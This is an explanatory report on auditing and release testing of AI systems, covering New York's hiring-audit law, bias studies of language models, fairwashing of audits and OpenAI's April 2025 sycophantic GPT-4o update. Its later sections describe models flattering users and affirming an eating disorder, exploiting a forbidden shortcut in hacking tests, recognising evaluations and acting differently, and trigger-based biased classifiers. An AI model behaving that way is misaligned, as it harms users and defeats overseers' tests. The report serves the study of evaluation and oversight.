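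Before using the tool, the employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, and each group's number of applicants, rate and ratio. It must also publish how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown, and the date it began using the tool.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and DCWP states that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". As a behavioural gate, the law therefore blocks a tool with no recent audit but allows one with a ratio of 0.3. Other laws still forbid discrimination, so an employer that publishes a poor ratio and does nothing takes a legal risk.

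Many readers of these audits compare the ratios with the four-fifths guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Under this guideline, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The EEOC calls the guideline a rule of thumb, and it isn't the legal definition of discrimination.

### A ratio of 0.75 that could be chance

Suppose that a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 45 of 200 women. The selection rates are 30% and 22.5%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.225/0.3, or 0.75, which is below the guideline. The gap is 7.5 percentage points, and its standard error is

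√(0.3 × 0.7/200 + 0.225 × 0.775/200) ≈ 0.044

or 4.4 points. The gap is about 1.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least this large about 9% of the time, so it isn't significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.54 to 1.05. This range includes both equal treatment and a tool that selects women little more than half as often as men. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, the auditor would need about 540 people in each group.

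In a large sample, by contrast, a tool can meet the guideline despite a real gap. If it selects 3,000 of 10,000 men and 2,700 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.9, well above the guideline. But the gap is nearly five standard errors, so it is almost certainly not due to chance.

Comparing every group with the most selected one makes low ratios even more likely, because the most selected group often has a high rate partly by chance. If a perfectly fair tool selects 30% of everyone, and an audit compares 14 combinations of sex and race with 200 people in each, the lowest ratio will typically be about 0.7.

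Many real groups are far smaller. In one of the examples in DCWP's rule, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, giving them the lowest ratio, 0.79. If it had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90. Audits are much easier to interpret if they report a confidence interval next to each ratio, but the city doesn't require them to.

The median can also be a misleading cut-off for tools that give scores. Suppose that two groups of equal size have bell-shaped scores whose averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. The audit would report an impact ratio of about 0.85, based on the share of each group that scores above the median. If the employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, the actual impact ratio for interviews is about 0.66, because a small difference in averages has a larger effect at the top of the range.

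### What the published audits contain

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for aud
reports and the required notices to applicants. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The missing documents don't prove that the other employers broke the law, since an employer can decide that its tool isn't covered and doesn't have to tell anyone why. The study's title refers to this uncertainty about whether an employer is complying.

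Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours over 18 months looking for every published audit. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports, which contained 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one, although an industry report puts the share that use software to track applicants above 98%. (Such software doesn't always fall under the law.)

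At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is a share of audits, so it can be high even when few individual ratios are low, as in *Null Compliance*, where 96% of 386 ratios exceeded 0.8. A report in that earlier study contained about 30 ratios. If each has a 4% chance of being below 0.8, and the ratios are independent, about 70% of such reports will contain at least one low ratio. Some of the low ratios probably came from chance in small groups. All the low ratios were for race or for combinations of race and sex, and none was for sex alone.

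Missing data make the ratios harder to trust. In 83% of the audits, the auditors didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several they lacked this information for most of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected s of the a applicants known to belong to a group, and the group of x further applicants is unknown, the selection rate lies between

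s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

The extremes assume that all x applicants belong to this group and that the tool selected either none or all of them. If 100 applicants of unknown sex had also applied in the earlier example, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 15% to 48%. With the men's rate held at 30%, the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.6.

With these bounds, 70% of the ratios for which the calculation was possible could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants were distributed like the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

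About 16% of the reports relied on test data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores have the same distribution in every group, so such an audit tends to give good ratios whatever the tool does. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which the definition doesn't allow.

### Enforcement and changes in 2026

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's work between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's blog post. The Comptroller's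 auditors found at least 17. DCWP had received only two complaints in two years, but this is weak evidence that employers complied, because city staff correctly routed only three of the auditors' 12 test calls.

A system that depends on complaints also requires rejected applicants to know that a tool was involved, that the law covered it and that the audit was missing or out of date.

DCWP has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells bias audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, reports that the agency has more money, more staff and a new research division. The law firm says algorithmic decisions are among the agency's priorities and advises companies to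 list their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

Federal policy has moved in the other direction. The city's rule takes its sex and race categories from the EEO-1, a form on which employers report the make-up of their workforce to the EEOC. The commission first voted to scrap the form in July 2026, according to *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied* (Morrissette, 2026), an opinion piece defending the form. In December it voted 2–1 to end the data collection, according to *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026). The city's audits can continue because they use applicant records rather than these forms, but the city may have to write its own list of categories.

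The four-fifths rule may disappear too. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring, probably the ones that contain the rule. Readers would then lose the usual benchmark for judging the city's ratios, though auditors would still calculate them the same way.

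### The European Union's broader duties

The EU's AI Act classes systems for recruiting and selecting people as high-risk. An amendment, reported in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

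| | Local Law 144 | AI Act, for hiring tools |
|---|---|---|
| Main responsibility | Employer | Company that supplies the system, with separate duties for the employer |
| Who does the assessment | Independent auditor | Usually the supplier itself |
| What it covers | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness, security, records and human oversight |
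| Minimum ratio between groups | None | None |
| When it applies | Since July 2023 | From December 2027 |

The Act requires suppliers to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and to take steps against them. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to do this. They must also protect systems against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes, neither of which a New York audit covers. A supplier that substantially changes a system must repeat the assessment.

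As written, these duties come much closer to a full release pipeline than New York's. But suppliers mostly assess themselves, and the Act doesn't require them to publish selection rates by group. In New York, a rejected applicant can at least look up an impact ratio if the employer has posted one.

The Act also requires that people be able to oversee and overrule the system. This may protect applicants less than it appears to. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen candidates with help from a simulated AI. Participants chose candidates of different races equally often without the AI, but when its recommendations favoured one race, they chose candidates of that race up to 90% of the time.

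### Why a realistic prompt matters

Many employers can now ask a general-purpose language model whether to interview an applicant. A tester can check such a model for bias with pairs of résumés that are identical except for a name that suggests a different race or sex. This is the same method as the paired-prompt check for coding models, and it needs neither real applicants nor correct answers.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed how much the rest of the prompt affects a model's bias. Earlier tests used short, generic prompts, and telling the model not to discriminate seemed to remove any bias. Karvonen and Marks added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They tested several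 open models and commercial ones including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups, despite the instruction not to discriminate. Where there was a bias, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models also inferred race from clues such as the college a candidate had attended. Their written reasoning gave no sign of the bias, so a reviewer who read the explanations wouldn't have noticed it.

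The 12-point gap was the largest across many combinations of model and prompt, so the typical gap was smaller. A gap of this size is also more serious when interview rates are low. Rates of 30% and 42% give an impact ratio of 0.71, while 80% and 92% give 0.87.

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias inside the model. They compared the model's internal activations for different groups to find a direction v that represents race or sex. Whenever the model reads a résumé, their method replaces the activations h with

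h′ = h − (h · v)v + (m · v)v

where v has length 1 and m is a neutral midpoint between the groups. Every applicant then has the same value along that direction. This usually reduced the gap to below 1 percentage point and always to below 2.5, with little loss of performance. An employer can't do this with a model it reaches only through a web service, because the method needs access to the model's internals.

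Other experiments have found biases in different directions. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested models that rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. The models favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of tests. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had five chat models score about 361,000 randomised résumés. The models scored women higher than equally qualified men, but scored Black men lower. These differences could change the chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

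These studies used different models, tasks and prompts, so their results don't necessarily contradict one another. But an employer can't safely assume that its own tool has the bias found in a published study, or that it has none, especially since newer versions have replaced most of these models. The employer should test its own system with the prompt and cut-off it intends to use. If interview rates are around 30%, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 3,800 résumés per group. That is many more applicants than most employers have, but a modest number of queries to a language model. Pairing the résumés usually reduces the number needed.

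Names signal race imperfectly because they can also suggest age or social class. A paired test also has the same weakness as the lender's gender-swap test. It would miss a tool that marks down gaps in work history, even if women in the applicant pool have more of them. An impact ratio could reveal that difference, but it could miss a model that treats otherwise identical résumés differently if differences in qualifications balance out the selection rates. Employers therefore need both tests.

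### Explicit answers and implicit associations

Testers learn even less by asking a model directly about stereotypes. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied eight models that developers had trained to avoid harmful answers and that looked unbiased on standard tests. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure how quickly people connect groups with ideas.

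In the language-model version, the model gets two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a list of words about home and work. It has to write one of the names next to each word. The bias score is

(share of Julia's words that are about home) + (share of Ben's words that are about work) − 1

If the model assigns the words at random, each share is about a half and the score is about 0. A score of 1 means every word follows the stereotype, and −1 means every word goes against it. For example, if 90% of Julia's words are about home and 80% of Ben's are about work, the score is 0.7.

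Bai and colleagues tested language models for 21 stereotypes and found stereotyped associations across race, gender, religion and health. They also asked the models to make decisions about two people at once, because psychologists find that comparing two people reveals bias better than judging each one separately. GPT-4, for example, tended to recommend candidates with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical work and those with white-sounding names for supervisor positions.

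One objection is that the tests force a choice. A model that must give one person the clerical job and the other the supervisor's job can't treat them equally in a single answer, whereas an employer may score each applicant separately. Psychologists also disagree about how well the human version predicts behaviour. Bai and colleagues partly answer this objection, because their association scores predicted the models' decisions better than an older method based on the models' internal representations of words. Even so, an association score doesn't estimate how many applicants a tool will wrongly reject.

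The format matters for release tests too. An employer that asks a model to rank applicants against each other should test it on rankings, because a test that scores each applicant separately could miss a bias that appears only in comparisons.

### Is the audited model the one in use?

Each of these results applies only to the system tested. Gerchick and colleagues found that audits often lacked a version number, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a change in ratios from 2023 to 2024 came from a new model or from different applicants. If a hiring tool is built on a hosted language model, the supplier can update the model without the employer changing anything, and the employer can rewrite the prompt the day after the audit.

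If everyone is honest, careful records solve most of this problem. The bank's pipeline stores the hash of the model artefact with every decision, and an auditor can check that the same hash appears in the audit. For a language model, the artefact should include the prompt, the sampling settings and the cut-off. A hosted model also needs a fixed version that the supplier promises not to change.

A dishonest company could show one model to auditors and use another on applicants, which researchers call fairwashing. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove that an auditor who can only send queries through an interface the company runs can't detect any substitution that meets the fairness threshold. The auditor sees only the substitute's answers, which can be the same as a fair model's. Extra queries don't help,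 because they go to the same substitute. The paper cites the 2024 European Parliament elections, when researchers found large differences between TikTok's official data interface and what users saw, which they could notice only because they had both sources.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that uses the auditor's prior knowledge of the task. The auditor privately collects labelled examples, then checks whether the company's answers are fair and whether they are accurate enough to come from a model that anyone would use. A company that changes answers to look fair will usually make some of them wrong. Suppose an honest model disagrees with the auditor's labels on fewer than 150 of 1,000 applications. If the company's model disagrees on 100, and the company changes 80 correct answers to close the gap between groups,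 the total rises to 180 and the auditor has reason to investigate.

The auditor must keep the examples private. If the company knows them, it can always choose answers that pass both checks, since the method assumes that a fair and plausible model exists. The chance of detection also depends on how far the labels are from equal selection rates. If the labels already give every group the same rate, the company can correct a biased model's answers by moving them towards the labels and still pass the accuracy check. Choosing labels is also difficult in hiring, because experts often disagree about who should get an interview, and past decisions may contain the bias the auditor is looking for.

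The other paper by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, on imperfect sources, suggests comparing the company's answers with independent data. For a hiring tool, these might come from applicants who agree to share their results. The two sources rarely match perfectly, so the auditor needs to know how often they would agree if the company were honest. Call this rate p. If the company has changed a share γ of the answers, the expected share of mismatches is

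γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p)

If p is 94.2%, an honest company would produce about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons, and one that had changed a tenth of the answers would produce about 19. In an experiment on census data, the researchers detected manipulation 70% of the time with 127 such comparisons out of 750 queries. The auditor must estimate p without the company's help, because the company could supply a figure that made its manipulation look like ordinary noise.

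The experiment guessed people's gender from their names, which New York's auditors can't do when calculating their ratios. A separate check on whether two sources agree would serve a different purpose, but the city would need to make clear that the check is allowed.

Independent data may be spread across many organisations, each with a small and unusual group of applicants. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets auditors share counts by group instead of the applications themselves. In one test where the counts were simply added up, two dishonest auditors working alongside 20 honest ones could make an unfair language model look fair by inventing numbers. The method instead collects counts over many rounds and gives less weight to any auditor whose reports don't fit its own earlier ones. Models with a moderate or large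 bias never passed as fair, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, but models close to the fairness limit were harder to judge. The method also assumes that the company can't distinguish audit queries from ordinary ones.

Cryptography could give a stronger guarantee. The company would first publish a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each decision, it would supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the output came from the committed model but keeps the weights secret. If the audit used the same commitment, applicants could check that they faced the audited model. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note in their paper on imperfect sources that regulation doesn't currently support such proofs. Producing one for every answer from a large language model would also take a great deal of computing.

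The commitment has to cover the prompt and the cut-off as well as the weights, or the company could change either without invalidating the proof. The proof also can't show that the audit covered the right inputs. The BadFair classifiers discriminated only when a trigger was present, so an auditor could have tested the model in use and still found almost nothing wrong.

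## GPT-4o in April 2025: a flawed update that passed its launch checks

In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI knew it was testing the model that people would use, which an outside auditor can't always know. The update did well in most of its usual checks, and OpenAI released it. Four days later, the company began withdrawing it because the model had become sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have.

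OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is short and attributes the problem mainly to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training, the launch checks and the decision to release. Both come from the company that made the mistake, and neither gives test scores. However, OpenAI admits in the second that it overruled a warning, which it had little reason to invent.

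### From release to rollback

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg report of someone who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which it wrote. OpenAI found that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

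Late on Sunday night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

### What had changed in training

OpenAI updates its models with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The rewards come from several signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

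The April update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI wanted to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the total reward is

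reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × feedback score

A balanced answer gets a main score of 0.8 and a feedback score of 0.5. An agreeable answer gets 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on feedback, w | Reward for the balanced answer | Reward for the agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Raising w from 0.2 to 0.3 leaves the balanced answer ahead, so that change would pass if tested alone. A second change of the same size puts the agreeable answer ahead, and training then pushes the model towards it.

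OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and described no experiment that measured how much each change contributed. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

### What the launch checks measured

The table summarises the checks as OpenAI described them. An A/B test gives some users the new model and compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one.

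| Check | What it measured | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Expert testers | Whether the model seemed helpful, respectful and true to OpenAI's principles in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | Not reported |
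| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

For models that might have dangerous new capabilities, OpenAI also checks whether they could help with severe harms such as biological weapons, and has people try to provoke failures. OpenAI said its safety evaluations could block a launch, but it used its tests for deception and false statements mainly to track progress.

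None of these checks specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it, and company researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But OpenAI had not turned either into a launch test, so a model could break the rule and still be released.

The good results are therefore not very surprising. A sycophantic model can still solve equations and write working code. The blocking safety tests mostly covered people who want the model's help to do harm, whereas this update put ordinary users at risk by encouraging them.

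### Why users approved

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the fault, even though it involved real users. It measured their approval, which the update's training had rewarded, so a rise in thumbs-up ratings would mainly have shown that the training had worked. A larger test would not have fixed this, because it would only have measured approval more precisely.

Later experiments suggest that people tend to prefer agreeable chatbots. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) reports that Hall and Hart (2026) had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that challenged them or an ordinary one. People enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one wrote longer replies and felt they had learned more.

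A study in *Science* found a similar preference alongside a possible harm. According to *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), the study included experiments with 2,405 people, who were more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise after one conversation with a sycophantic model. They also trusted the model more, so it would do well on an approval score despite these effects.

Users gave OpenAI both the favourable ratings and the complaints. One explanation is that users give a thumbs-up to a single answer, but after several days of use they can notice that the model praises everything. OpenAI admitted in its first account that it hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, which supports this explanation. A small test is also likely to miss rare but alarming answers that hundreds of millions of users will find. Slowing the staged release would have helped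 only if OpenAI had also measured something other than approval.

### A warning without a threshold

Before the launch, the update had good scores, but some testers felt uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

The decision to launch was harder than it looks in hindsight. The testers hadn't explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. The update was also one of several to GPT-4o's personality, and a company can't release much if one person's dislike is enough to stop a release.

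Still, the testers were the only people in the process whose job was to notice problems that the metrics might miss, so good scores were a poor reason to dismiss their concerns. OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days and asked the testers for examples of what bothered them. If the examples had shown the model praising bad ideas, the company could have written a quick test and run it on both the old and new versions.

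A company can also set a threshold for such warnings in advance. Suppose eight testers each record a verdict before seeing any scores or talking to one another. If each has a 10% chance of objecting to a sound update, at least three will object about 4% of the time. If each has a 50% chance of noticing a real fault, at least three will object about 86% of the time. Investigating whenever three or more testers object would then be a workable rule. The company would need records from earlier launches to estimate these rates, and testers who share habits and opinions are less independent than the calculation assumes.

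### What OpenAI promised

In its second account, OpenAI promised to treat problems with behaviour, including deception, reliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do so based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, improve its other evaluations, let volunteers try some models early, give testers' impressions more weight, and announce even small updates with their known limitations.

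The sycophancy tests appeared within months. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), one of the documents that AI companies publish to describe a model's tests and risks, reports these scores on fixed prompts that could provoke a sycophantic answer:

| Model | Sycophancy score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 |

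In early A/B tests of the fast version, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with GPT-4o. These tests improved on the 2025 A/B test because OpenAI examined the answers themselves instead of relying on whether users liked them.

OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If the same grader supplied the reward and the launch score, the model could have learned to avoid the flattery that grader detected while keeping subtler forms. The fall in sycophancy in real conversations is reassuring, but a grader that misses subtler flattery would miss it there too. A hand-scored sample would be better evidence, especially if nobody uses it in training.

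### Which behaviours companies test now

OpenAI expanded its tests in an October 2025 update, adding sets for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and for conversations about mental health. In the GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI reports that acceptable answers on the mental-health set rose from 68.4% for GPT-5.1's reasoning version to 91.5% for GPT-5.2's. The prompts are deliberately difficult, so the earlier figure doesn't mean that a third of ordinary answers were unacceptable.

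OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers a longer list of behaviours. OpenAI tested whether the model follows restrictions, reports when a tool is broken and describes its own coding work honestly. For mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, it used simulated users who react to the model's answers over a long conversation. These tests can reveal problems that build up gradually, which single questions would miss.

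In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model was markedly less sycophantic than the previous version but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are roughly the opposite fault. A company needs to measure both, because if testers score only how often a model gives in when a user wrongly objects, a model that never changes its mind gets a perfect score, even though it also ignores users who are right.

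### Does a bad result stop a release?

OpenAI introduced alignment tests that GPT-6 Astra models had to pass before employees could use them widely as coding agents, so this behavioural gate applies even before public release. OpenAI added it because of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the same rule doesn't necessarily apply to a chatbot's tone.

Companies have released models that did worse than earlier ones in tests of sensitive conversations. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share an underlying model, handled conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than an earlier model in some tests. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat service, and said it was working on a training fix for later releases. Developers who build on the model don't automatically get that prompt.

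A prompt can be an effective fix. Lee cites a Georgia Tech simulation in which a single instruction not to simply agree led to 73.8% fewer answers that went along with delusions. But OpenAI considers system prompts a more limited remedy than further training.

In August 2026, OpenAI faced a choice quite similar to its earlier one with GPT-4o. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the previous ChatGPT model in simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI released it anyway because tests with real users had shown no increase in undesirable answers. It said it would keep monitoring the model and investigate the discrepancy between the two results.

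This time OpenAI looked for harmful answers, not just approval, and the simulated conversations were deliberately harder than normal use. But a test with real users needs to be very large to detect a change in something rare. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a harmful answer, a test needs about 780,000 conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase at the usual 5% significance level. OpenAI has enough users to run such a test, but it doesn't report the size of the one it ran. Without that figure, it is hard to know how much weight to give the reassuring result against the worrying one.

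Expert testers' findings have also differed from test scores at Anthropic. According to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), a reposted news article, the company's testers found that Claude Opus 4.7 was prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback", but its sycophancy score was about the same as those of earlier models. Both findings can be true, because an average over many situations can hide a weakness in one of them. Anthropic released the model and published both results, so users at least knew about the discrepancy.

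### Tests by outsiders

In the same comparison, Opus 4.7 scored noticeably better than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. Anthropic developed both the test and Opus 4.7, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

The *Science* study provides one, though it doesn't cover models released after its publication in March 2026. Researchers at Stanford gave 11 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, real requests for advice and compared the answers with people's. People endorsed the user's behaviour 39% of the time. By Lee's reading, the models did so 49 percentage points more often. English-language reports say "49% more often", which would be a much smaller difference, but Lee points out that the most agreeable model endorsed users 94% of the time, 55 points above the human average.

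The researchers also used about 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Most commenters on each post had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. Forum commenters may be harsher than a good adviser, so sycophancy may not explain the whole gap.

In Hall and Hart's experiment, the ordinary chatbot affected people in much the same way as the one instructed to agree. This suggests that a model can be much less sycophantic than the April 2025 version of GPT-4o and still be more agreeable than is good for its users. A gate that only compares each new model with the last one would not detect this fault if both models had it.

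### Faults that nobody has listed

Companies often add a test after something goes wrong. OpenAI wrote its sycophancy test after the GPT-4o update. In 2026 it wrote another after some of its models behaved badly in an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The new test gave models very hard hacking exercises along with a forbidden shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit the shortcut in 55.4% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in none, although OpenAI warns that this is only limited evidence of how the models would behave in other situations.

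Such tests help prevent a known fault from returning, but the next fault may be something nobody has thought to measure. A partial remedy is to compare the old and new models on the same past conversations. OpenAI did this with 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and an automated monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's answers as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The monitor still relies on a list of problem categories, which has grown from six to 11.

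People could read a random sample of the paired answers without any list and describe how the new model differs. With the April 2025 update, they would probably have noticed that it praised users more. They would then have had to decide whether the change was bad, and OpenAI got that decision wrong.

Models may also recognise a test and act differently in it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, an automated judge linked such recognition to a choice the model made.
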